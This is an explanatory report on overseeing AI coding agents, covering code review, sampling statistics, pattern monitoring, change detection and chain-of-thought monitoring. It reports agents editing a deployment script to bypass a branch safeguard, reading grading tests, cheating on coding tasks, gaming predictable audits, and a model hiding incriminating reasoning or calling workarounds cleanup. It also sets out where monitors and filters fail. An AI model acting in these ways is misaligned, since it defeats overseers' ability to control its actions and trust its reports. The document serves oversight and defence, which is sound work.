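Even a reviewer with enough time can misjudge a change if they start from the agent's account of it. An agent usually submits code with a fluent explanation of what it does and why. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that this explanation sets the reviewer's expectations. The reviewer then checks whether the code matches the stated intent instead of working out independently what it does. If an agent describes an edit as "remove flaky test", the reviewer looks for a flaky test and may not ask what else the test was checking.

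The argument is plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues based it on public documents about AI developers and didn't observe any reviewers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem with safety documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they write that AI-generated text can look coherent even when no one understands the system it describes.

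Reviewers can also approve a series of individually reasonable changes that together weaken a system. Suppose an agent proposes twenty changes over several months, and each one exempts 3% of the commands that the system still logs, perhaps because they are noisy. After all twenty, the system logs 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the commands it logged at the start. The reviewer of the twentieth change compares it only with the version left by the nineteenth, so nobody sees the drop from 100% to 54%.

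People cause the same drift without an agent's help. In the pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a company grants permission exceptions, deletes alarm rules that never caught anything and leaves its review rules alone while the volume of code grows. Each decision makes sense by itself, but they all weaken oversight because they respond to the same pressure to work faster. This too is a hypothesis about how companies behave, and confirming it would take records that only the developers have.

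### Ways to strengthen review

A company can hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer has formed a view of the code. Sumner did this with his AI reviewers, and auto mode's classifier also works without the agent's explanations. Neither case shows how much this helps, because nobody had the same reviewers judge the same code with the explanation in view. Hiding the explanation can also make review harder, since reviewers often struggle to understand a change and a good explanation helps. A reasonable compromise is to show the original request and the diff first, have the reviewer write down what the change does, and only then reveal the agent's explanation and discuss any mismatch.

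For files that affect safety, such as permission settings, logging code and shared instructions, a company can require two people to approve each change. If two reviewers each catch 60% of harmful changes and err independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The second reviewer adds less if both have the same blind spots, for instance because they read the same explanation, or if one is much weaker, like the human testers who would have added almost nothing to Anthropic's classifier. If 5% of the invented fleet's lines are in such files, two reviewers need a total of 15 hours a day to read them, a tenth of the time one person would need to read everything. The agent must not be able to edit the list of protected files, or it could remove a file before changing it.

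A rule like this also needs software to enforce it. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a language for writing development rules that software then enforces. Its basic pattern has two human roles, an architect and a reviewer, alongside any number of agents, and certain objections halt the work until a person decides. One person may hold both roles, so a company that wants two readers has to specify that. In the paper's tests on standard bug-fixing tasks, a working method made no difference when agents received it as written advice, but raised the success rate by 14 to 22 percentage points when software enforced its steps. These results support enforcing the process, but the tests didn't measure whether two people catch more harmful changes than one.

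To detect gradual weakening, someone has to compare the system with a fixed earlier version, not just with yesterday's. In the logging example, a quarterly comparison with the original settings would reveal the missing 46%, which no single diff showed. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors also track the number and age of permission exceptions, and the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity. These checks take little effort, but they can detect a problem months late.

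Automated tests of fixed security properties can work faster than code review. Such a test might confirm after every change that the agent cannot write to the log store, or that the system logs every command on a required list. The test examines the resulting system, so it can detect a broken property whether one large change or twenty small ones broke it. It also needs no explanation from the agent. However, it covers only properties that someone thought to write down, and someone has to keep them current. Carlucci and colleagues examined published safety frameworks and found descriptions of such controls, but nobody named as responsible for the policies behind them.

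Review by another model is the only remedy here that could keep up with all the code. The company that He and colleagues studied used it on 84% of pull requests, and Sumner used it on every line. Nobody has published a detection rate for either case. Prifti and colleagues cite research in which models struggled to correct their own work without outside feedback and favoured their own output when acting as judges. Using a fresh session and telling the reviewer to be hostile probably reduce this favouritism, but they don't help if the author and reviewer are copies of the same model and lack the same knowledge.

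### When the checks themselves fail

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) followed a person who depended almost entirely on these remedies. She operated a platform that handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice, and had built it with coding agents despite having no training in software engineering. She could not realistically read the source code, so she approved plans, tried out new features in a private copy and decided what went live. Separate agents reviewed each change without seeing the development conversation. The agents had no access to production data.

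This worked well for anything she could see on a screen. The faults that escaped were in things she couldn't see, and the checks meant to reveal them had failed too. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks never return a result and 88 pass, that method gives a pass rate of about 98% instead of 88%.

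The most damaging fault came from a monitor that could attempt repairs automatically. It mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform's operations. If the monitor could only have alerted a person, the mistake would have wasted some of that person's time and done little other harm.

Ferris and Bonilla drew on two interviews and six months of project records, which cover only the failures that someone eventually discovered. One operator's experience also can't show how common such failures are. The builder and the reviewing agents came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots. The researchers found that the operator's checks covered 69 of 84 items from outside security standards she had not used. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it measures only whether a relevant check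 existed, not whether it worked.

Her best precaution, after fixing a failure, was to have it deliberately recreated and confirm that the new check caught it. A company could test its reviewers the same way, by planting faults in a few proposed changes, counting how many the reviewers report and removing the rest before the merge. Because the company would know how many faults it had planted, it could calculate a detection rate, which it can't get from a revert rate.

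## What can a sample of actions show?

A sample of agents' work can show fairly well how often something goes wrong, but it is a poor way to catch a particular failure.

Suppose agents in the hypothetical fleet skip the full test suite in 100 of the day's 1,000 sessions. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen sessions will find about 10 with skipped tests and estimate the rate at 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 4% to 16%. That is precise enough to show that the problem is widespread. But the reviewer will not have seen the other 90 or so sessions with skipped tests, or any faults that got through in them.

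As the fleet grows, a sample of the same size estimates a rate about as well but finds a smaller share of the cases. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's standard for sampling company accounts, states that the number of items in the population has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. If the fleet ran ten times as many sessions, reading 100 of them would still give about as good an estimate, but it would find only 10 of the 1,000 sessions that skipped the tests, instead of 10 of 100.

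### The chance of including a harmful action

If a share p of all actions is harmful, a randomly chosen action is harmless with probability 1 − p. All n actions in a random sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of including at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the invented day, 20 of the agents' 200,000 actions were harmful, so p is 0.0001. A 1% sample contains 2,000 actions, and the chance that it includes at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. On roughly four such days in five, the sample would contain nothing harmful.

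The formula assumes independent draws, but a reviewer would not check the same action twice. For large samples it is more accurate to start from the 20 harmful actions. If the reviewer checks a fraction f of the day's actions, the sample misses each harmful one with probability 1 − f, and misses all 20 with probability of about (1 − f)²⁰. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the reviewer has to check 13.9% of the actions, or about 28,000. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful actions they see, the required sample doubles to about 56,000. Even at ten seconds each, checking those would take 156 hours, slightly more than reading all of the fleet's merged code, and the reviewer would catch fewer than three of the 20 on average.

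A company could also reach a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful action by checking 1% of actions every day for 15 days, if the rate of harm stayed the same and the reviewer recognised every harmful action. This is practical for a fault that keeps recurring, such as a badly chosen permission setting, but the agents would have taken about 300 harmful actions by the end of the 15 days.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measured how long random sampling takes to find a first example. In one data set, from coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, 1.1% of the actions were clear cases of cheating. A reviewer reading in random order reached the first case after 91 actions on average. This matches the expected wait of 1/p, where p is the share of actions that are clear cases, since 1/0.011 is about 91. At the invented fleet's rate of harm, the expected wait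 would be 10,000 actions.

### What a clean sample allows

When a reviewer finds nothing, the useful question is how high the true rate could still be. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They say it is valid for samples of more than 30.

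If the reviewer finds nothing harmful in 2,000 actions, the true rate could therefore be as high as 0.15%, or 300 harmful actions that day. This is an upper limit, not a best guess. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, the limit doubles to 600. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need to review about 30,000 actions and find none harmful, even if they could recognise every harmful action they saw.

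Auditors use the same arithmetic. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept that the true rate is probably below 5% (3/60), but two deviations would be too many. A 5% limit may be fine for invoices that lack a signature, but it would be too high to be useful for agents that delete logs.

Two of PCAOB's other rules are also useful for checking agents. An auditor who can't check a chosen item should ordinarily count it as a deviation. Under this rule, a company would count an agent session with missing records as a failure, whereas the healthcare platform's audit report left out checks that returned no result. PCAOB also warns that sampling recorded items can't reveal items that nobody recorded. To find unpaid bills missing from the books, an auditor might start from later payments. A reviewer who suspects gaps in an agent's log likewise has to sample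 from something the agent doesn't control, such as the network's own record of connections.

### Single actions or whole sessions

A reviewer could instead sample the 2,000 actions as ten complete sessions. If the 20 harmful actions are in 20 different sessions, the chance of including at least one is still about 18%. But harmful actions may well cluster, since an agent that finds a way around a check can use it again minutes later. If all 20 are in one session, a 1% sample of sessions has only a 1% chance of including any of them.

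A clean result is also weaker evidence when the sample consists of whole sessions. Actions within a session depend on one another, so ten clean sessions are closer to ten observations than to 2,000. Ten is too few for the rule of three, but solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of sessions containing harm. A reviewer who finds nothing in ten sessions therefore cannot rule out harm in about 260 of the day's 1,000 sessions.

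Reading a whole session lets the reviewer see what led up to each action. Suppose 1% of sessions are sampled, and a reviewer who reads an entire session recognises the harm 90% of the time. If all 20 harmful actions are in one session, the chance of catching the harm is 0.9%. Sampling 1% of single actions would do equally well if the reviewer recognised only 4.5% of harmful actions out of context, because the sample has 20 chances to include one.

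Single actions are the better unit to sample when one step can reveal the harm. If only the order of events can reveal it, whole sessions are better, because a reviewer who sees one action out of context may have almost no chance of recognizing the harm. A sensible compromise is to draw single actions at random, show the reviewer the steps just before and after each one, and open the full session if anything looks odd. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests saving time by reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. That covers more sessions, but it would miss a weakened test in the middle of a transcript that was only partly read.

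### When a bad sample holds up the whole batch

Factories use samples to decide whether to ship a batch. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, the military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. Untested bullets might have failed in battle, but firing every one would have left none to ship. An inspector tests a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a simple plan specifies the sample size and the most defects the sample may contain for the lot to pass.

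The invented fleet could treat its 300 daily code changes as a lot. Reviewers would check 30 of them and release the lot only if none of the 30 weakened a safeguard. If 15 of the 300 changes weakened a safeguard, the sample would include at least one of them about 80% of the time, and people would then review the whole lot. If there were only 3 such changes, the chance would fall to 27%. The plan would therefore usually catch a widespread fault but probably miss an isolated one. NIST stresses that the purpose of this kind of sampling is to judge whether a lot is acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

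This approach requires a batch that can be held until someone has tested a sample from it. Bullets can sit in a warehouse, and changes to shared scripts or instructions can wait in a queue. But an agent has already run most of its commands by the time anyone draws a sample.

Harold Dodge, a statistician who helped popularise the method, wrote in 1942 that inspectors should check important characteristics more heavily and check less when past quality has been good. Checking less makes sense for a stable production line but is riskier with an agent that changes its own tooling, because the good record may come from tooling it has since replaced. A company that adopts Dodge's rule should return to heavier checks after each new model or major change of tooling.

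### Looking harder where the risk is

Dodge's advice about important characteristics applies within a sample too. In stratified sampling, a reviewer divides the actions into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. In risk-weighted sampling, the reviewer gives riskier groups or actions a higher chance of selection. Suppose half of the invented fleet's harmful actions are among the 2,000 that touch tests, logs, permissions or shared instructions. The company can still check only 2,000 actions in total, and it splits those checks evenly between this group and the rest.

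| Group | Actions | Harmful | Checked | Weight of each harmful action found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to tests, logs, permissions and shared instructions | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Everything else | 198,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 198 |

On average, this sample includes about 5 harmful actions a day, 25 times as many as the 0.2 in a purely random sample of the same size.

The raw count would be misleading, since 5 harmful actions in 2,000 is 25 times the true rate. The reviewer therefore weights each harmful action by one divided by its chance of selection. An action from the sensitive group had a one in two chance, so it counts as 2, while an action from the other group had a one in 198 chance and counts as 198. The sensitive group contributes 5 × 2, or 10, on average. The other group yields a harmful action about once every 20 days, so it contributes 0.05 × 198, also about 10. The estimate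 is unbiased because its average, 20, equals the true number. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to project the errors in each group separately and add the results.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any given day. On about 19 days in 20, the reviewers find nothing harmful in the larger group, and their estimate is around 10. On the remaining day they find one harmful action, and the estimate jumps to around 208. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating rare failures of language models, where the weights can become extremely large for cases the sampling scheme rarely selects, making the estimate unstable.

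Sampling more heavily where harm is likely can save a lot of work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 1,000 weighted samples to estimate how often rare harmful answers occur, and the results mostly matched estimates from 10,000 unweighted samples. But that experiment could generate new answers as needed, while a reviewer of past actions can only choose from those in the log.

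PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable. In the invented fleet, the company could use its entire budget to review the 2,000 sensitive actions. That would include all 10 harmful ones in that group, but the company would learn nothing about the other 198,000 actions. PCAOB requires every item in the sampled population to have some chance of selection, and weighting the results can't correct for a group that nobody checks.

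### Reviewing the most informative decisions

A company also has to decide which actions are risky or unclear enough to review. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) reports that Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety, proposed that people review "the machine's most interesting and informative decisions", where feedback would most reduce uncertainty about what people want. In his example, a phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. It has never done anything similar, so it sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who asks the owner how they felt about it. The phone learns from the answer when to interrupt in future. Because people review few decisions, they can spend hours on one that took the machine a second.

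The main objection to sending people only the cases where the system is unsure is that this misses its confident mistakes. Zhong and colleagues describe coding agents that had looked up the correct fix in a project's history instead of working it out. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model judged it unsuspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue.

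Davey also points out that a human evaluator may know less than the machine and wrongly correct a good decision. Christiano's answer was to have other AI systems help evaluate decisions. That may help people understand the decisions they review, but it doesn't help them find the decisions that nobody flagged.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares auditing every action in 149 recorded runs with auditing only the actions that a filter marked as risky. A model that audited every action flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs. Adding the filter cut the number of audits by about 71% and halved the false-alarm rate, but detection fell to 72.8%. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the filtered one missed. In five of them, the auditing model received the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. In the others, the filter failed to pass those actions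 on, in some cases because the log gave a button's number instead of its label, so the filter couldn't identify what the agent had clicked.

Random checks can reach actions like these, because selection doesn't depend on how an action looks. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with checks based on a confidence score, which may come from a separate model. An auditor checks every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random share of the rest. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so the auditor checks more. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The method weights each error by one divided by its chance of being checked, as in the table above.

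The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape auditing near a chosen target. Random checks would have to cover 90% of all decisions, or 180,000 a day in the invented fleet, to hold that share to 10%. The combined method can reach the same target with far fewer checks if the scores are informative. If the scores are poor, it still meets the target in the long run but saves less work.

However, this guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

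(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors,

where γ is the random-check rate and η controls how far the threshold moves at each step. With γ at 5%, 1/γ is 20. After one day with 20 harmful actions, the permitted gap is therefore more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. After 100 such days, the same term contributes only 1 point.

Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right, but the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts clearly were not. The method came close to its targets on two safety data sets, but people had judged 21% and 30% of the responses in those sets unsafe. Those conditions are very different from a fleet in which one action in 10,000 is harmful.

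### Consulting a person on rare, random cases

An older idea of Christiano's, which he calls a human in the counterfactual loop, relies entirely on random selection. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists it as a project with a recommended grant of $50,000. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that, whenever it needs a human judgement, predicts what a person would say if asked and acts on the prediction. It consults a person with only a very small probability, for example 0.001%, and the real answer can arrive long afterwards.

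At that rate, the invented fleet would consult someone about two of its 200,000 daily actions. The person could spend half a day on each, avoiding the hasty judgements that permission prompts encourage. Their answers would also show whether the system predicts people well.

The random draw has to come after the system has made its decision, as Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains. If the system can't predict the draw, the checked decisions can't differ noticeably from the unchecked ones, so good behaviour on the first group is evidence of good behaviour on the second. A system that could predict the draw might behave well only when someone was going to look. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise treats predictable audits as worthless against an agent that games them. The PCAOB accepts a sample of every hundredth item from a random starting point, which is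 fine for invoices, but an agent might learn the spacing.

The main objection to Christiano's idea is that the system may wrongly predict that a person would allow an action, and almost always nobody is there to stop it. Claude Code's classifier made a similar mistake when it classified dangerous actions as having the user's consent. Arbital acknowledges this risk but argues that prediction errors would become rare in systems that understand people very well.

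Two checks a day would be slow to reveal whether a system had reached that point. After a year, the person would have judged 730 actions. Even if they had approved of every one, by the rule of three the harm rate could still be as high as 0.41%, or about 820 harmful actions a day.

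## How does pattern monitoring work?

In pattern monitoring, software reads all of the agents' actions and picks out a small part for a person to judge. A random sample, by contrast, leaves most of the actions unread.

### From a log entry to a judgement

Suppose a company wants to know whether its agents are weakening the tests that check their work. Monitoring for this takes seven steps.

1. Software outside the agent records every action. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a separate layer that carries the traffic between agents, tools and data and produces the audit records itself. The company then doesn't depend on the agent's own account.
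2. A program or a model describes each record by features, which are properties that software can count or compare. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses how often an agent calls each tool, and how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence of tool calls into another. For tests, a feature could be the number of edits to test files.
3. An engineer picks a period of normal work and measures the same features over it, which gives the baseline.
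4. A program or a model scores new activity by how far it departs from the baseline, or by how well it fits a description of known misbehaviour.
5. The program raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the engineer has set.
6. A person opens the alert, looks at the actions behind it and decides whether anything was wrong.
7. An engineer uses that decision to adjust the features, the threshold or the monitoring model's instructions.

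An alert at step 5 means only that something is unusual. Agents also edit more tests when a team starts a large new feature, so someone has to investigate before the company acts.

Keeping the decisions from step 6 lets a company compare its monitor with human judgement. *Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by coding agents in production use, calibrates its model-based classifiers on human-labelled samples.

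Feeding decisions back can also make a monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating that their tool had found and added them, with comments, to the instructions of several monitoring models. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular tricks at the expense of its broader judgement. A company should therefore retest its monitor on cases with known answers whenever it changes the instructions.

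### Within a session: steps that matter together

To find harm that depends on the order of events, a model reads a session from the start, along with the user's request. It then answers a question, such as whether the agent changed a rule and later relied on that change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of a model released that September, gives a clear example from a simulation built on past coding tasks at the company. A user asked the agent to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch blocked an attempt to do so. The agent then edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy again. Either step alone could look like normal work, because engineers often edit deployment scripts and the user had asked for a deployment. A monitor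 that sees both steps after the blocked attempt has good evidence that the agent edited the script to get past the safeguard.

Reviewing a whole session can also show how an agent reached a correct result. In six tasks described in *AgentSpy* (2026), the agent read the test files that would be used to grade its work. In at least one run, it did this before writing the solution. Testing the finished code would not reveal this. All six cases involved the same model, so they don't show how common this is among agents in general.

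Some sequences are simple enough for a fixed rule to detect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for repeated failed steps and unusual orders of tool calls, plus regular manual reading of some sessions. For example, a rule could raise an alert whenever an agent fails a test, edits the test and then passes it. Such rules take almost no compute to run, but this one would miss an agent that first moved the test to another folder.

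Having a model read the actions takes more computation, and how much depends on how soon the company wants an answer. If a monitor re-reads the whole session after each of its 200 actions, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 200, or 20,100 actions. If it reads the session so far after every 20 actions, the total is 1,100, but the agent may take up to 19 more actions after its first harmful one before the monitor reads it. Reading the session once at the end takes the least computation, but by then the agent has finished.

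### Across sessions: grouping and counting similar cases

Some behaviour looks harmless in any single session and is a problem only because it happens in hundreds. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find such cases in conversations with Claude. Similar tools for sorting general text already existed.

A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, a model gives each group a title and arranges the groups under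 broader headings, and an analyst looks through them.

In one case, Clio grouped a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groupings alone.

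The method is cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, although an agent's session is usually much longer than a chat and would cost more to summarise. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. That is good evidence that it can map common activity, but we can infer little from it about how well Clio detects rare misconduct. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

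The same approach works for notes that agents write for later sessions. Suppose that in 60 of the invented fleet's sessions, agents write notes advising later sessions to skip the full test suite after small edits. The wording differs each time, so a search for one phrase would miss most of the notes. Clustering by meaning would show the analyst one group of 60. *Taxi* (2026), on analysing agents' work at large scale, counts this kind of repetition among the costly problems that are hard to find, because the same unneeded step can recur in thousands of runs without causing an error.

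*TraceDance* (2026) later applied Clio's method to agents. The researchers sorted 10,000 sessions from Claude Code and 10,000 from another agent, OpenClaw, into 20 groups by subject and 20 by type of task. If a session grew so long that software compressed its earlier part, they used only what came before the first compression. That was enough to identify the task, but a monitor built this way would miss a change the agent made to a safeguard late in a long session.

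Hodoscope, a tool built by Zhong and colleagues, groups single actions instead of sessions. A model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out project-specific names. The tool then places the summaries on a map and highlights areas where one set of sessions has more actions than the others. Comparing ordinary tasks with coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating revealed separate clusters for edits to test checks and for code written for special cases. Reviewers following the tool's order reached the first clear case of cheating at about the 4th action, compared with the 91st in random order.

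The speed of pattern monitoring depends on having a baseline for comparison. A company could compare sessions from before and after an agent changed a shared script. If agents weakened tests just as often before the change, the map would show little difference between the two groups. A behaviour that occurs in only one or two sessions may not form a visible cluster.

### Over time: detecting a change in a rate

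Suppose the invented fleet's agents normally edit existing tests 4 times a day, and the rate rises to 6. If edits occur independently, a daily count with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of √4, or 2. A common rule flags any day more than three standard deviations above the mean, which here means 11 or more edits. At the new rate, the rule would flag only about one day in 23.

A cumulative sum finds the change sooner because it adds up small excesses:

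S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

Here x_t is the number of edits on day t, m is the normal mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at 0. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and explains how engineers usually choose the numbers. They estimate m from a period of normal operation and set k to half the smallest rise they want to detect quickly, so k is 1 for a rise from 4 to 6. The threshold h depends on how many false alarms they will accept, and here it is 8.

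While the rate is normal, S changes by 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 a day on average, so it keeps falling back to 0, where the rule stops it. Once the rate is 6, S grows by 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 a day on average and reaches the threshold after about 8 days. A single day with 20 edits would add 15 and set off the alarm immediately.

The threshold trades delay against false alarms. The table gives averages for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events.

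| Threshold h | Days to an alarm if the rate is 6 | Days between false alarms if the rate is still 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 41 |
| 8 | 9 | 270 |
| 12 | 13 | 1,600 |

The average for h = 8 is slightly above 8 days because S has to exceed the threshold, not just reach it, and some days run against the trend. The single-day rule would give a false alarm about once in 350 days, which is not much better than the cumulative sum's once in 270, and it takes more than twice as long to detect the change. Raising h from 8 to 12 adds four days of delay but makes false alarms about six times rarer. This is worthwhile for one chart and matters even more with many, since a company that runs 100 charts with h = 8 would get a false alarm about every three days.

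An overseer may also need to detect a fall in a count. If agents stop running the full test suite, for example, the number of runs drops, but the sum above would stay at 0. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* notes that a user can plot two sums, one for increases and one for decreases. The second adds m − x_t − k each day. An overseer would use the first to monitor requests for wider permissions and the second to monitor records that should arrive from a logging system.

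The method is poor at detecting a rise smaller than the one it was designed for. If edits to tests go from 4 to 4.5 a day, S still falls by half an edit a day on average, and only a chance run of busy days will set off the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses Page's method to decide when an agent should stop reusing something from its memory, corrects an earlier claim that the delay in such cases is infinite. The delay is finite but can be longer than the usual time between false alarms, so an alarm is then little evidence of a real rise. A smaller k would detect the slow rise, but it would require a higher threshold or cause more false alarms.

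An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possible sources of a change, including users' requests, the model, its tools and its refusal policy. If edits to tests rise on the day the company installs a new model, whoever reviews the alarm has to work out whether the new model cheats more or just writes more code.

Settings that work for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rules tuned to detect worsening answers in long dialogues with GPT-4o-mini and then applied unchanged to two other models. A cumulative sum detected only 6 of 18 worsening dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 dialogues where nothing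 had changed. Although the study used dialogues rather than agents' sessions, a company that replaces its agents' model should expect to set m, k and h again. Its monitoring is least reliable while it collects the data needed to set them.

### Why most alerts are false

Because harm is so rare in the invented fleet, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. With the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier, 83% detection and 0.4% false alarms, a monitor would raise each day

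- 20 × 0.83, or about 17 true alerts
- 199,980 × 0.004, or about 800 false alerts.

Only 17 of roughly 817 alerts are real, about one in 48. Judging them all at five minutes each would take 68 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people.

In general, if a share p of actions is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

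When p is tiny, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. If the monitor caught every harmful action, 20 of its 820 alerts would be true, which would hardly change the reviewers' workload. If it still caught 83% of harmful actions but flagged only 0.04% of harmless ones, 17 of its 97 alerts would be true, or about one in six.

The usual way to lower the false positive rate, f, is to add a second check. The 0.4% rate already includes one. Without it, the company would get about 17,000 false alerts a day. The company could add another stage and have a slower model read the whole session behind each alert. Suppose this model confirms 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 15 true alerts and 40 false ones would remain each day, so more than a quarter of the alerts people see would be real. The slower model would read the context of only 817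 actions instead of 200,000, which keeps the cost down.

Each added stage also discards some true alerts. In this example, the share of harmful actions that reach a person for review falls from 83% to about 75%. The calculation also assumes that the slower model can distinguish the remaining false alerts from the true ones. If both models make the same mistakes, such as treating a user's vague remark as permission, the second adds computing costs but corrects few of the first model's errors.

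Grouping alerts by session also helps. If false alarms fall at random, about 55% of the 1,000 sessions contain at least one, so merging the alerts in each session reduces 817 items to roughly 550. Counting the alerts in each session helps more. Only one or two harmless sessions would have five or more, so if one agent took all 20 harmful actions in a single session, its roughly 17 alerts would stand out. If the harmful actions were spread across 20 sessions, most of those sessions would have one or two alerts each, like hundreds of harmless ones, and reviewing only sessions with five or more would miss nearly all of them. Ranking sessions by their number of alerts is therefore a good way to decide what to read first, but it doesn't justify discarding single alerts about tests, logs or permissions.

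In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. If one cleanup script sets off 300 alerts a day, a reviewer can judge it once and an engineer can write an exception for it. The exception should cover only that version of the script, because otherwise an agent that can edit the script could use it to do other things unobserved.

### Reading the agent's reasoning or only its actions

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this reasoning, which may reveal the purpose of an action. For example, an agent might delete a failing test because the test was out of date or just to get a passing result. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but the reasoning may show why the agent did it.

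OpenAI compared three monitors that all saw the agent's task. One also read the agent's reasoning, another read its actions and their results, and the third read everything. Each monitor answered questions about what the agent had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score counted both misses and false alarms, so a monitor couldn't do well by flagging everything. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions.

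Anthropic appears to have found the opposite. When its engineers let auto mode's classifier read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks the shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Anthropic's classifier decides whether a user permitted one action, and the agent's account can mislead it. OpenAI's monitors had to infer why an agent did something, which is often hard to tell from its actions alone. Anthropic regards the methods as complementary, because an action may break a rule even if the agent hides its intentions, and the agent's reasoning may reveal those intentions when its actions look harmless.

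That second safeguard has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the system card, the main cause is that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and sometimes empty. Much of the gap closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long. In some tests a difference remained because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced. Astra also tended to describe a workaround on a coding task as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction.

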